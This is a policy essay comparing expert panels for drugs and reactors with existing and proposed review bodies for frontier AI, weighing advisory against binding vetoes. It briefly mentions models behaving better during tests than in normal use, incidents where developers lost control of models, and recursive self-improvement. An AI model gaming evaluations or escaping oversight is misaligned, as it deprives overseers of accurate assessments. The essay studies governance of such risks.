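The Commission almost always follows the committee. The US Environmental Protection Agency also has to explain its departures, but it rejected its air quality panel's advice on fine particles in 2006 and on ozone in 2008. The difference is probably that the agency has its own scientists, who can build a case against the panel, while the Commission relies on the committee's assessment. National governments also have less reason to oppose an opinion that their own delegates helped to write.

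Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 47 applications for new medicines that failed between 2021 and 2025. Companies withdrew 31 before the committee gave an opinion, and the committee refused the other 16. Twelve of the refused companies asked for a re-examination. Five of them then withdrew, and seven received a second refusal. The study leaves out drugs that won approval on re-examination, so it can't show how often re-examination succeeds.

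The refusals took an average of 523 days, mainly because companies took long pauses to answer questions. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* examined 330 withdrawals from 2006 to 2024 and found that in 87 percent the company had not convinced the committee that the benefits outweighed the risks. Counting only formal refusals therefore misses most of the committee's influence.

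The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on the theory that clearing amyloid plaque would help patients, without asking its panel about that theory. The European regulator examined the theory and found too little evidence for it, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*. The European arrangement prevents approvals like the FDA's because the Commission has no separate reviewers who could find another basis for approval.

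### Lecanemab: refused, reconsidered, approved

In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab, the later amyloid drug that had slowed patients' decline by 27 percent in its main trial. Alzheimer Europe's *Eisai and Biogen to seek re-examination of the negative EMA opinion* (2024) noted that regulators in the United States, Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had already approved it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024), the committee thought the benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. That risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant.

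Eisai, the applicant, asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude those people, who made up 274 of the trial's 1,795 participants. Among everyone who took the drug, 12.6 percent had brain swelling and 16.9 percent had small bleeds. Without the high-risk group, the figures were 8.9 and 12.9 percent, and the benefit was about the same. On November 14 the committee recommended approval for people with one copy or none, with a controlled access program and regular brain scans.

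Eisai had changed the proposed use to address the committee's reason for refusing, without running a new trial. The FDA similarly limited the cancer drug Blenrep to patients with fewer alternatives, but FDA officials, not the panel, decided whether the narrower use answered the panel's objection. In Europe, the committee that had objected made that decision.

A skeptic could say that the risk of swelling fell by less than a third, which is a modest reason to reverse the refusal. The committee also considered submissions from patients, carers and doctors during the re-examination, and outsiders can't tell how much these influenced the outcome. The committee most likely reversed itself because the first decision was close.

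Before authorizing the drug, the Commission asked the committee whether safety information that had emerged since November changed its opinion, and whether its wording on safeguards was clear enough. In February 2025 the committee answered that its opinion could stand, and the Commission authorized the drug on April 15 (Mehta, 2025, *Lecanemab Alzheimer's therapy approved in Europe*). The re-examination had taken 112 days, and the Commission took another 152 to reach its decision.

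The Commission's questions were reasonable because the information was new, and the Commission left the scientific judgment to the committee. But the authorization came 21 months after the FDA's traditional approval, and national payers still had to assess the drug, according to Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer’s disease in the EU* (2025). The FDA also let people with two copies of the variant take the drug, with a prominent warning. Whether Europeans lost much by waiting depends on how a patient weighs a small slowing of decline against a small chance of serious harm, a choice the European system made for everyone.

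### Compared with a panel that only advises

| | US ethics board | European drug committee | FDA advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials approve after a refusal? | No | Yes, with reasons, but they almost never do | Yes |
| Appeal | Response to the same board | Re-examination by the same committee | None needed, since the FDA can still approve |
| Time | Days to more than a year | 210 days, plus pauses | Usually a day or two of meetings |
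| Consistency | Boards often differ on the same study | One committee for the whole EU | Varies with temporary members |
| Who answers for a mistake | The institution | The Commission, which relied on the committee | The FDA |

The FDA's panels are the fastest because the agency's staff do most of the work before and after the meeting. Much of the difference comes from the European committee's 210 days covering the whole scientific review, rather than from its power to refuse. The veto adds time mainly when a panel says no, because the applicant then has to persuade the same people instead of going around them.

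An appeal also matters more when a refusal is final. The FDA can correct a panel it thinks was too strict, but an ethics board's mistake stands unless the board changes its mind. Europe's re-examination is a better protection because it has deadlines and the committee must give reasons for its final opinion, though it would be even stronger if different people made the second decision.

Responsibility is hardest to assign in Europe. If lecanemab harms many patients, the Commission, which signed the approval, and the scientists whose advice it followed can blame each other. Responsibility was clearer at Hopkins because a federal agency could suspend the university's research after a volunteer died. But the agency acts when boards approve studies they should have refused, and researchers whose good study a board has blocked have no similar body to turn to.

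## Expert panels for advanced AI: what exists and what is proposed

None of the expert bodies that now examine advanced AI models in Europe, the United States or Britain can stop a release, whereas a research ethics board can stop a study. An EU panel has the most formal standing of these bodies. It can send the European Commission an official warning about a model, but the Commission may ignore the warning. Bills and company proposals would go further, but most would let officials block a model and have experts only test it and report.

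The table covers existing bodies. Its last column shows which of the five designs each body most resembles. The designs range from optional consultation to a binding vote.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What they can see | What starts a review | If officials disagree | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Their own evidence, and company documents if the Commission agrees to request them | A majority vote of the panel, or a request from officials | The Commission need not act | Consulted if the agency wishes, though it can also speak up unasked |
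| US and UK testing institutes | The governments that employ them | What companies agree to share | An agreement with the company | Officials may ignore the results | Consulted if the agency wishes |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Published research | A yearly report | It advises on no particular decision | None |

### The EU scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations poses that risk. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 68 of the Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the office, and a 2025 implementing regulation sets out how the panel works.

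The European Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 but did not appoint the 60 members until June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then the duties on companies had applied for ten months. The Commission publishes the members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. Most work at universities, and no more than three share a nationality. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Their two-year terms are renewable, so in 2028 the Commission will decide whether to reappoint them, including any who have criticized it.

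Panel members cannot have conflicts of interest with AI companies. That rule is hard to apply in such a small field, because people learn to test AI models mainly by working with the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for developers before release. Excluding everyone with such experience would leave the panel less able to judge what a company tells it.

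The panel's main power comes from Article 90. If members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert must set out the facts and reasons and be approved by a simple majority, which means 31 votes if everyone takes part. The panel can send an alert without a request from an official, just as the US reactor committee has long been able to act on its own initiative.

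The panel has much less control over what information it gets. It cannot demand documents from a company. A third of the members can authorize a request for them, but the request goes to the Commission, and the AI Office may refuse to pass it on. The panel could therefore end up like the ethics board at Johns Hopkins, able to object but without the information that would give it reason to. The office can also, if it chooses, appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would get them much closer to the evidence.

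An alert matters because the Commission can act on it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and require the company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

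However, Article 90 does not require the Commission to use any of these powers after an alert, or to explain why it has not. The Commission must give detailed reasons whenever it departs from the advice of the EU's drug committee. Adding that duty to the AI Act would add little work, and it would let outsiders see when officials had set a warning aside.

The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Commission's page about the panel, updated on November 5, mentions that meeting but no alert. The panel was only five months old then, so this is weak evidence about whether it will ever issue one.

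### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain rely on government staff instead of an outside panel. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry. Their researchers test models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Companies give them access voluntarily. The two bodies cannot delay a product and do not certify that a model is safe.

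These institutes resemble the FDA's own reviewers more than its advisory committees. Their full-time staff have secure computers and can run tests that part-time advisers could not. But the institutes work for governments that want the benefits of AI, and they do not have to debate their findings in public.

The US system became more formal in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system and asked whether it stops companies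 from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because its institute depends on access to those models.

A secret framework also hides disagreements. If federal testers advised against a release and officials allowed it anyway, people outside the government and the company might never find out. This would not count as an override, because the testers are not an advisory committee, but the public would face the same risk with less warning. In 1956, by contrast, one dissenting commissioner was enough to bring the reactor committee's doubts to Congress.

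### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly made the first appointments in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel summarizes research on AI's risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and publishes a report each year. It has no right to inspect a company's models, and it may not prescribe policy. Its reports could still help a national review panel by settling some scientific questions in advance.

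### Bills that would give reviewers more power

Legislators have proposed stronger arrangements, and the companies have made their own proposals. The table leaves out bills that rely only on fines and reports from companies.

| Proposal | Who chooses the reviewers | What they would see | What would start a review | If officials disagree | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Governor and legislative leaders | A state agency's draft rules | Each new rule | The rule could not take effect | One-way veto, but over rules only |
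| California SB 813 (2025) | Attorney general approves private bodies | What the developer submits | The developer's application | The attorney general could withdraw a body's approval | None, since certification is optional |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Code, training data and the model itself | A planned release | The department runs the tests itself | Consultation required, but with government staff |
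| Senate draft (September 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Release of a highly capable model | Government decides, and the company can sue | Not yet clear |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Government agencies, or bodies they license | The model, and the company's work from inside | Mandatory testing | Government decides | Consultation required |
| OpenAI's two principles (November 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | A model reaching an agreed threshold | Not specified | Not clear |

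California came closest to giving an AI panel a veto. Under SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, a state agency would have written rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them. The rules could not have taken effect until a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approved them. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts on AI safety and on weapons, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The board would have had no authority over individual models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

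SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no such board. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

SB 813, another California bill, would have private organizations certify AI models. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve these organizations, which supporters call independent verification organizations. Developers would not have to apply, but certification would give them some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Verifiers could therefore grant or withhold something developers want, which advisory panels usually can't. But verifiers would compete for developers' business, and asking fewer questions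 might be the easiest way to win it.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. On request, they would also have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), which is far more than an FDA panel sees when it reviews a drug. The bill would make testing compulsory but doesn't say what result a model must achieve. It would leave that decision, the hardest one, for later and have the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

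The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The bill would also stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake".

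The second draft, unlike the first, would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. It would also require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by Reuters. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

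The reported terms would let a company challenge a refusal in federal court, but they include no similar route for someone who thinks the government has wrongly allowed a model. Members of the public might be able to sue under general administrative law, as the plaintiffs in the Plan B case did, but that case took years, and an AI model can reach millions of people within days. Officials would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit after a refusal than after an approval.

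### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government control over the pace of development.

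Each company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would then test the models. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, to check that its safety practices operate as it describes. Of these proposals, this one best addresses the problem of what reviewers can see, because evaluators inside a company can notice what it leaves out of the material it gives a visiting panel. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

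Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The Senate draft, as reported, covers only release. The broader scope matters because a model can cause harm before release, for example by helping a company build a stronger successor that nobody has checked. To slow that process, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

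Amodei's outline would let experts test, inspect and report, but give them no vote in the government's decision. The administrative process he mentions could include a public panel, or a duty for the government to respond to one, but his principles don't require either.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the tests, the embedded evaluators and the power to block. But Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says disputed judgment calls look unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. It estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

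The disagreement affects how much a review panel would have to do. An inspector can check a cap on computing power by measuring it. If companies may instead proceed once their safeguards are good enough, someone has to judge the safeguards, and experts will often disagree. The safeguards rule fits the risk more closely, since it lets a company with good safeguards go ahead, but it requires the kind of decision on which officials in other fields have overruled their advisers.

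### OpenAI's two principles

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits. They suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

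A measure can show that a company has reached a threshold, but not whether its safeguards are good enough to continue. The two principles don't specify who would decide that, and they give outside experts no vote. If the companies judged one another, each might be lenient because it would soon need the others' approval. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the idea as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body judges the safeguards, but about right if the companies can raise the limit whenever they reach it.

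### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that they can easily afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised that possibility two days after the November proposals. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had portrayed alarm about AI as a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies don't need to capture a regulator if they write the regulations themselves.

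A second criticism is that the proposals are too weak. Amodei's earlier essay compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay Anthropic's public share offering. The November outline partly answers the first point, since under it the government could block a model, but it remains a proposal, and the evaluators inside Anthropic are there because the company allows it.

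The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its merit than the company's motives, because a rule can protect large firms and reduce risk at the same time. One leading developer published a blueprint in June that would strengthen CAISI but also override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would suit a company that prefers one regulator to fifty. Amodei's outline is harder to explain as self-protection. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas and says that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 would give certified developers some protection from them.

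The burden on small rivals depends on whom a law covers. The revenue threshold in the Great American AI Act would exempt most start-ups, and the other federal proposals target the most capable models, which few companies can afford to build.

Capture is a more direct danger when developers choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. An evaluator who wanted more work from the developer would have a reason to be lenient. Under the November outline, government agencies would do the testing or license the organizations that do it. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but the conflict of interest remains if developers can still choose among licensed testers. The government could remove that conflict by assigning testers to developers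 and paying the testers from a fee that every developer owes, whatever the result.

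## Should an AI review panel advise or bind?

Policymakers, companies and campaigners increasingly want independent experts to assess AI models, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But an assessment doesn't settle what happens if the experts think a model is dangerous and the government wants it released. A law could let officials ignore the experts, require officials to explain why they disagree, let the experts block a model, or leave the decision entirely to the experts.

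### The case for advice only

Releasing a powerful model exposes some people to risk for the benefit of others, and voters should be able to remove whoever made that decision. A model that speeds up medical research may also help criminals break into hospital computers. Experts can estimate both effects, but weighing one against the other is a value judgment. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The MPs also listed the lack of any power to halt a deployment among ten gaps that the government should close.

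Officials may also know more than a panel. Security agencies learn who is trying to misuse AI and what rival countries can build, which part-time advisers may never hear about. A panel might reject a model because it is too good at finding software flaws, even though the government urgently needs that model to find and repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

Panels can also be wrong, be too narrow or have conflicts of interest. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and government, has asked who holds science advisers to account (Jasanoff (2013), in *Watching the Watchers*). Officials can discount a panel like the one on peptides, where most of the newly appointed members ran clinics offering the products. If that panel's votes had been binding, the objections of the FDA's scientists would have had no effect. When they led the FDA, Califf and Bumpus told a public meeting that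 the law gives decisions to full-time civil servants, and that the agency wouldn't need advice if advisers and staff always agreed.

Advice can also influence people other than the official who receives it. The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA* recounts that the Institute of Medicine urged the FDA to use public committees more often, and that the political scientist Susan Moffitt set out to study their effects empirically. RAPS describes a theory that public review helps because doctors who understand a product's risks may prescribe it more carefully, and the agency may need to make fewer embarrassing corrections later. Hospitals and insurers could act on an AI panel's doubts, as they did on the FDA panel's doubts about aducanumab. Public warnings help less against criminals, because a warning about what a model can do may attract them.

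### The case for a binding vote

These arguments assume that officials weigh the advice in good faith, but officials may have strong reasons not to. Developers profit from being first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Amodei's company was winning that race. Governments also want speed, for economic growth and an advantage over rival countries. Advice influences officials least when they badly want to approve a project. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission announced the date of the Fermi reactor's ground-breaking before his agency had decided whether to allow construction.

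Some harms are also irreversible. A regulator can take a bad drug off the market, though often slowly, but a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because anyone may have made a copy. A wrong refusal usually causes a delay of some months, and the panel can correct it. This difference is the strongest reason to make a refusal final.

A veto also gives companies a reason to test properly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval based on the results. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would, so the company runs more tests. A company with other products in development also has a reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator.

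A veto would also help reviewers get information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models. Reviewers with a veto could refuse any model whose developer withheld evidence.

But the benefits for testing and access require only that somebody has a veto. FDA officials already have one over drugs, and the November proposals would give one to the government. Giving a panel a veto as well makes sense only if officials would sometimes approve models they should refuse. A panel veto also gives officials more reason to choose the panel's members for their views, as the health secretary did with the vaccine committee.

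### Making officials answer the panel

Requiring officials to explain why they rejected a panel's advice leaves the decision with them but makes the panel harder to ignore. This works best when the panel has answered the same question that officials must decide. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, defended committee votes at the FDA partly because voting forces a committee to make the same approve-or-refuse decision as the agency.

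In mid-2026 the US government restricted an AI model without any such duty. Anthropic had expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the White House responded with export controls barring foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to enforce and shut the models down for weeks. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic said officials had earlier helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe.

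Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI because it expects officials to favor some companies and punish others. But it thought the informal system was worse in some ways, since a law on approvals would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. So people who want less regulation also have a reason to support a duty to explain, which would protect companies from arbitrary refusals and the public from careless approvals.

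The main weakness of relying on court review is delay. EPA lost in court over its 2006 limit on fine particles and did not lower the limit until 2012. An AI model could reach millions of people before a judge reviewed the case. A law could reduce this problem by requiring officials who approve a model against the panel's advice to publish their reasons and then wait, perhaps two weeks, before the approval takes effect.

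The law professor Adrian Vermeule would go further. *The Parliament of the Experts* (Vermeule, 2009) argues that expert panels' votes on facts, causes and predictions are likely, on average, to be more accurate than an agency head's own judgment. Vermeule would require the agency to follow a clear majority on such questions unless it had a good reason to doubt the panel itself, such as members having a financial stake or not having seen a classified report. Reading the same evidence differently would not be enough. Under this rule, the FDA could have disregarded the peptide votes, but it could not have approved a drug merely because its officials found the data more persuasive than the panel did.

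Vermeule's rule depends on separating facts from policy, which Jasanoff thinks nobody can do in advance. Her *Expertise and Regulatory Science* summarizes her book *The Fifth Branch* as arguing that advisers and officials draw the boundary between science and policy while giving and receiving advice. Answering "Is this model safe?" requires both facts and a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. If officials must accept the panel's answer, the panel has made policy, but if they can call any disagreement a matter of policy, the rule does not constrain them.

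Asking the panel narrower questions would make it harder for officials to disguise a disagreement about policy as one about facts, or the reverse. For example, it could vote on whether a model would let someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience make a dangerous virus, then vote separately on whether to release the model. The first vote would still involve some policy judgment, because members would have to decide how likely success must be before they vote yes.

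### An illustrative model of a veto

Under a one-way veto, a model needs approval from both the agency and the panel. Vermeule (2011) discusses older arrangements of this kind, such as upper chambers of parliament and the US Senate's power to reject a president's nominees. A simple calculation shows when the second approval is worth having. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such rates for AI.

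Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI systems are unsafe, and that the agency approves 20 percent of the unsafe ones and 90 percent of the safe ones. By itself, it lets through 2 unsafe systems and 81 safe ones. Now suppose there is also a panel that is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the agency's. Both bodies will approve an unsafe system 4 percent of the time (20 percent of 20 percent) and a safe one 81 percent of the time (90 percent of 90 percent). Requiring both approvals therefore lets through 0.4 unsafe systems and 72.9 safe ones.

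The veto therefore stops 1.6 unsafe approvals and blocks 8.1 safe systems. It is worth having if an unsafe approval does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe system. That is easily true if "unsafe" means the system could help someone start an epidemic, but it may be false if "unsafe" means the system sometimes gives bad tax advice.

The answer also depends heavily on how many systems are unsafe to begin with.

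| Unsafe systems per 100 | Unsafe approvals stopped | Safe systems blocked | How many times worse an unsafe approval must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 8.91 | About 56 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8.1 | About 5 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 6.3 | About 1.3 |

A veto makes more sense for models that have already shown a dangerous ability in testing than for every new chatbot, where it would mostly block harmless products.

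A panel that always makes the same mistakes as the agency adds nothing, because it approves whatever the agency approves. A partial overlap can be worse than a complete one. Suppose both miss the same danger in half of the unsafe cases, perhaps because both rely on the developer's tests, but their false alarms are still independent. The veto then stops only 0.8 unsafe approvals and blocks as many safe systems as before, so approving an unsafe system must be about ten times worse than blocking a safe one for the veto to be worthwhile.

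In the model, overrides can also look better than they are. Of the 9.7 systems that the agency would approve and the panel would refuse, 1.6 are unsafe. An official who overrode all of these refusals would be right about five times out of six, and could easily overrule the panel several times without visible harm. But these systems are about seven times as likely to be unsafe as the average system the agency approves. If an unsafe system could do enough harm, the expected harm from overriding outweighs the benefit, even though most overrides turn out well.

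In the model, a refusal is permanent, which overstates the harm of a veto. If a developer can fix a system and return in two months, a false alarm causes only a delay. A panel that replaced the agency and was equally accurate would approve 2 unsafe systems and 81 safe ones, just as the agency does. Making both the panel's approvals and its refusals binding therefore helps only if the panel is more accurate than the agency.

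### The jury theorem

There is a mathematical reason to think a panel could be more accurate than a single official. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions, if 11 members are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. Vermeule's confidence in expert panels draws on Condorcet's result.

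The theorem also implies that a panel can be much less accurate than its members. If a misleading test leaves each member right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time. Independence matters too. Suppose each of the 11 members is right 70 percent of the time, but they belong to three groups of four, four and three, and the members of each group always agree because they trained in the same laboratories. The panel then has only three independent opinions, and its majority is right about 78 percent of the time.

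Hundreds of agency staff may also have examined a product before one official makes the decision. The comparison between panel and agency favors the panel most when that official has overruled the staff too, as Janet Woodcock did when she approved the drug eteplirsen.

Requiring more than a simple majority for a refusal would make the panel refuse fewer safe systems but approve more unsafe ones. If each of 11 members is right 70 percent of the time, a simple majority would refuse about 8 percent of safe systems and 92 percent of unsafe ones. Requiring eight votes would lower those figures to 0.4 percent and 57 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends, like the case for the veto itself, on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to refuse a safe one.

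### Where drugs and reactors are a poor guide

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet. Some of the differences between drugs and AI are practical, but others affect whether a panel's vote would mean anything.

The most obvious difference is time, since Europe's drug committee has 210 days to give an opinion and a leading AI model may have a successor by then. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models to a new US standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment. That is very little time to judge an unfamiliar danger. Under another developer's June blueprint, government testers could not block a model, and the company could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology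 observed that such a review binds only as far as the testers' capacity allows, so a government could weaken it by leaving jobs unfilled. But holding a model indefinitely would let officials punish a company by stalling. A better rule would hold the model until the panel votes but require the vote by a fixed date, so that unsatisfied members have to vote against release and give their reasons.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An FDA panel can discuss a drug's side effects in public, but an AI panel cannot publish instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which examines Hassabis's plan, warns that a testing body's findings would become national security assets and that the body would attract spies. Closed meetings would remove the public record that made the Plan B vote useful in court. The panel could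 preserve some of that record by publishing its vote, the type of danger and what the developer must change, while giving the details to judges and legislators in private.

An AI panel would also have far fewer independent experts to choose from. People who can test frontier models properly are scarce and work mostly in private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Banning members with ties to developers would shrink the pool further, but members with such ties may share the developers' assumptions. They would then tend to make the same mistakes as the developers and testers, which quickly reduces the value of a veto in the model above. One remedy is to fill many of the seats with people who understand the dangers, such as virologists and network security specialists. The panel should also be able to order some tests that neither the developer nor the agency designed.

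The most serious difference may be that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Doctors know how to look for liver damage, and a drug trial has enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell argue that some harms from AI have no known probability and that nobody has yet imagined others. They compare red-teaming, a common test in which people try to make a model misbehave, to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during tests than in normal use.

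A panel facing this uncertainty would often have to say, as the reactor committee did in 1956, that it lacked the information to give an assurance. Almost every model would pass if the law let the panel refuse only those shown to be dangerous, and almost none would pass if the law required proof of safety. The standard of proof may therefore matter more than whether the panel advises or binds. A practical standard could require the developer to have specific safeguards that work against specific dangers, since testers can check a safeguard more easily than they can prove that a model is harmless.

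Approval also means less for a product that keeps changing. A pill stays the same after the FDA approves it, but developers update models, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools. The reviewers would need to define which changes require a new vote and keep checking after release. Drug regulators' record on follow-up is not encouraging. In a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, five years after the FDA approved their drugs, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

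A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves may steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer may use it to build a more dangerous successor. A review at release would come too late to prevent either. Drug law offers a partial precedent for earlier review, since a company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new rules but finds it more practical to require tests before a developer uses a model to build the next one than to ban self-improvement. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough for that work. Enforcement would also be difficult. Carpenter and Ezell suggest regulators might detect large training runs from the computing power they need, but a company could much more easily hide its use of a finished model on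 its own computers.

### A narrow veto

The case is weakest for a panel whose approvals and rejections both bind the agency, because the agency could no longer check the panel, with little gained in return. For most models, it is enough for the panel to advise and for the agency to explain any decision to override it. Officials can correct many mistakes after release, and a panel veto over ordinary models would block too many good ones.

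A one-way veto is worth its drawbacks for a few decisions where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. The clearest example is publishing the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. Another is letting a model with untested safeguards help build its successor. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but even it warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The panel should give reasons for any refusal and offer a quick re-examination led by different members, as Europe's drug committee already does.

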